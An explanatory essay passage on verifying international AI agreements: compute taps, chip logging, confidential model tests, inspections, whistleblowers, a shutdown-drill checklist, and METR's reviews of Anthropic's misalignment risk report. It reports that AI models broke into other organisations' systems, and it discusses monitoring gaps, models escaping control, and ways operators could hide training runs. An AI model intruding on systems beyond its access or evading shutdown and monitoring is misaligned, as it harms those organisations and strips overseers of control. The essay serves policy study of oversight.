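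Re-running a developer's work can check whether the developer reported it honestly, as well as how much was done. The developer hands over its code, data and intermediate results, and a cluster that both sides trust repeats a sample of the work to see whether the results match. To know what to repeat, the verifier could use *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing between chips or in and out of a cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a tap that records all traffic in and out of a cluster. The tap would provide evidence about declared clusters, but it would not detect undeclared ones or show whether the recorded work was allowed.

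The hardware firm Amodo is building a pilot with taps and re-runs on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. A single rack is useful for finding engineering problems, but a frontier data centre has thousands of racks and an operator who might want the check to fail.

Chips could also record their own activity. With *secure boot*, a chip runs only approved system software, which can log what the chip does and sign the log so that others can detect forgeries. This gives the most detailed view of any method, but governments would have to trust the chip's maker. Chinese and American officials might each suspect a hidden back door in the other country's chips. Baker and colleagues also expect that determined attackers could break today's versions, so owners might have to replace many existing chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024),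 in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that owners could similarly defeat location tracking by faking the signal.

### Testing a model without revealing it

Suppose China wants to know whether an American model can help design a pathogen. The American developer won't hand over the weights, and China won't reveal its test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass the test.

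A secure facility could solve both problems. The two sides first inspect a small computing cluster and the program that will run the test. The developer then loads the encrypted model, the tester loads the encrypted questions, and the cluster releases only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", which leaves very little room to smuggle out the weights. A chip feature called *Confidential Computing* can offer similar protection by decrypting the material only for the approved program.

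Britain's AI Security Institute piloted a confidential safety test with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy technology. The pilot showed that cooperative partners can run such a test, but rival intelligence agencies would attack the equipment much harder.

The verifier still has to check that the tested model is the one in the data centre, in case the developer supplied a safer one for the test. The usual limits of model tests also apply.

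### Inspectors and whistleblowers

An inspector can count chips, compare serial numbers with the declaration, and look for broken seals or unexplained cables. This requires no new technology. Arms inspectors have long done comparable work, such as confirming the number of warheads on a deployed missile. But inspections may also reveal secrets about a data centre's equipment, capacity and defences.

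Visits to declared sites won't find undeclared ones, so some proposals add *challenge inspections*, in which one state demands access to a place it suspects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats these as critical. Under the draft, inspectors would also confirm that certain chips stay switched off. This is much easier than checking what a running chip is doing, but the owner can't use the chip while it is off.

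Employees know things that inspectors and instruments miss. An engineer might report a secret training run, a second set of records or an order to unplug a sensor. A whistleblower programme needs a safe way to report, protection from retaliation and perhaps a reward. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes ready to use, but note that nobody knows how well they would work. Their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A military project with fifty carefully chosen staff would be harder to expose than a company with five thousand.

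The reporting channels promised in the Paris Call would mainly help national authorities. If an engineer reported to a foreign government instead, the engineer's own government might call this espionage, especially if it had ordered the violation. An international agreement would need to say who may receive a report and what the employee may disclose.

### A worked example: a limit on training

Suppose states agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and that each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run at the limit needs

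10^26 / (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site draws 140 megawatts. A project of that size involves many people and leaves traces in chip orders, construction permits and electricity bills.

A cheat could split the same 100,000 chips among fourteen 10-megawatt sites, each of which might pass for an ordinary factory. Training would probably take longer than 29 days because the sites would have to exchange data over long distances. Intelligence agencies could also look for the links between the sites.

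Hiding the run inside a declared data centre may be easier. The shares that Kimpson and colleagues found came from A100 chips and might differ elsewhere, but they give a sense of scale. In a declared data centre of 100,000 chips, a hidden share of 0.41 is equivalent to 41,000 chips, enough to finish the run in about 71 days. A share of 0.059 is equivalent to 5,900 chips, which would take about 490 days. A fixed percentage error becomes more dangerous as data centres grow, because it can hide more chips. In one with a million chips, even the smaller share is equivalent to 59,000 chips, enough to finish the run in about 49 days.

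Inspectors who visit every three months might not detect a 29-day run until it was over, and slow detection makes cheating more attractive.

The limit also weakens over time, even if everyone obeys it. If a developer finds a method that reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, the run takes about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and is permitted. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on computation can hold indefinitely. They think inspectors could instead monitor the most advanced models, to give governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities spread. States could lower the limit every year, but inspectors would then have to find smaller runs among more legitimate activity.

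### A worked example: a shutdown mechanism

The shutdown clause in the Paris Call needs a different kind of check. To learn whether a developer can stop a model, an inspector would need to see:

1. a list of every place that runs the model or stores its weights, including training clusters, internal tools and rented servers, with evidence that the list is complete
2. who may give the order, how staff reach that person at night, and whether the stop system works without the model's help
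3. an unannounced drill on the live system, timed from the order until the last copy stops
4. the processes, accounts and access keys that the model's agents have created, with proof that the drill disabled them
5. an attempt by skilled attackers to block the order or restart the model
6. further drills after major changes to the model or the data centre

Inspectors cannot answer any of these questions by counting chips. Two companies could each own 100,000 identical chips and have the same chip declarations, satellite images and training records, even if one held a shutdown drill every month and the other had a stop button that nobody had connected. An inspector could prove that both companies had obeyed the 10^26 limit and still not know which could stop its model.

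Some of the same equipment would help during a drill. A sudden drop on the power meters would be good evidence that the chips in that building had stopped working, but it would not show whether a copy was still running on somebody else's server.

Most verification research does not address this kind of promise. Baker and colleagues focus on rules about models, data and code, and say their methods don't necessarily cover a company's general cybersecurity. But they think whistleblowers could reveal whether a company follows security practices that affect most employees' daily work. A full shutdown drill would be hard for employees to miss, so they could at least say whether one had taken place.

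Unlike chip counting, a drill interrupts customers and staff, and it shows the inspector how to disable the developer's models, which is information a rival's armed forces would want. States might therefore agree to a neutral inspector who reports only the time taken and whether every copy stopped.

### What METR could learn at Anthropic

Anthropic's recent work with METR shows how much an outsider can establish when the developer is willing to cooperate. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on *misalignment*, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The section argues that catastrophic harm from misalignment is unlikely and supports this with eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly.

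Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

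The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples led them to conclude that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The reviewers still had limited access. They based their review solely on the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument followed from its evidence but not independently verify that the evidence was accurate or complete. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers said its feedback did not change their conclusions.

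An honest company can also give outsiders an incomplete account by mistake. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff found more transcripts while assembling material for an outside review by METR, and that these contained a fourth incident, which the company's own search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

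On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal tools as its own risk team, and that it would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). In November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), this time after seeing extensive internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

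Readers could not examine much of the reasoning in the accompanying study of that speed-up. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it might help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted. But much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so other experts can't tell whether they would have reached the same conclusions.

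Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at any time, and that METR shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that this comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank can't withdraw its supervisors' legal powers. But METR has published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic, so its reviews are worth more than Gyges suggests.

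This arrangement would be much harder to use between the United States and China. A Chinese official has little reason to accept an American nonprofit's word about an American company, especially when the company has removed most of the best evidence. Both governments would need reviewers they trusted, or tests that didn't depend on trust.

### Ready soon, or years away?

Researchers disagree about how soon verification could support an agreement. Amodo, which has an interest in the matter because it builds verification tools, believes that checking compliance with rules on AI development is possible. It lists some claims that tools might eventually prove, such as that certain chips are only serving a model rather than training one. In July 2026, leading figures from the major developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development, which suggests they think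 the work is worthwhile but unfinished.

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic for a different reason. They rate satellites, whistleblowers and interviews as feasible within a year, and confidential checks by AI systems in one to four years. They accept that many of the best technical methods aren't ready, but argue that governments can often compensate by allowing more access, including physical inspections.

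Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible way around every technical obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheats could defeat the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress. Methods that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing before the two countries can agree on acceptable arrangements.

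Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that companies don't make standard, precise safety claims that an outsider could prove or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. Better equipment would not solve this problem, because even a perfect network tap could prove which model a company was running but not whether it was safe.

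Much of the disagreement stems from which rule states want to check and how much access they will allow. Inspectors with access could probably verify within a year or so that the chips in a known building are switched off. Checking that a busy data centre never trains a forbidden model, without exposing secrets, is likely to take years. The estimates for finding every hidden site are the least reliable, because a search that finds nothing may have missed one.

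Results from hostile tests should narrow the disagreement. Published results from a few failed attacks would be better evidence than more designs. Lucid Computing, a startup, is running such a test on racks of Nvidia's H100 chips. According to Amodo, a government-funded red team controls the test plan and publishes the results, including failures.

Arms control gives some reason for optimism about verification. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a treaty limiting the size of such tests came into force. But the earlier test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks describes as the category that required intrusive verification. Governments negotiating over AI may likewise agree to limit large training runs, which are relatively easy to see, but leave out promises about how companies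 use and control their models.

### Who lets the inspectors in?

Participants in a non-binding agreement can invite inspectors, but the agreement doesn't give inspectors a legal right to enter. A state normally decides which foreign officials may work on its territory. In a treaty, it can accept a duty to admit inspectors, and turning them away is then itself a breach. Baker and colleagues point out that in nuclear non-proliferation, others may also presume that a state that refuses to cooperate is hiding something.

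Under a non-binding text, a government can withdraw its invitation to inspectors even after they arrive. Other participants may conclude that it is hiding something, as they might under a binding treaty, but they can't claim that the refusal broke international law.

A government's invitation may not be enough to get foreign inspectors into a data centre, because a company usually owns it and only a law or a contract can oblige the company to cooperate, as with access to models. Similarly, a declaration may encourage employees to speak to inspectors, but it does not override a secrecy law that makes doing so a crime.
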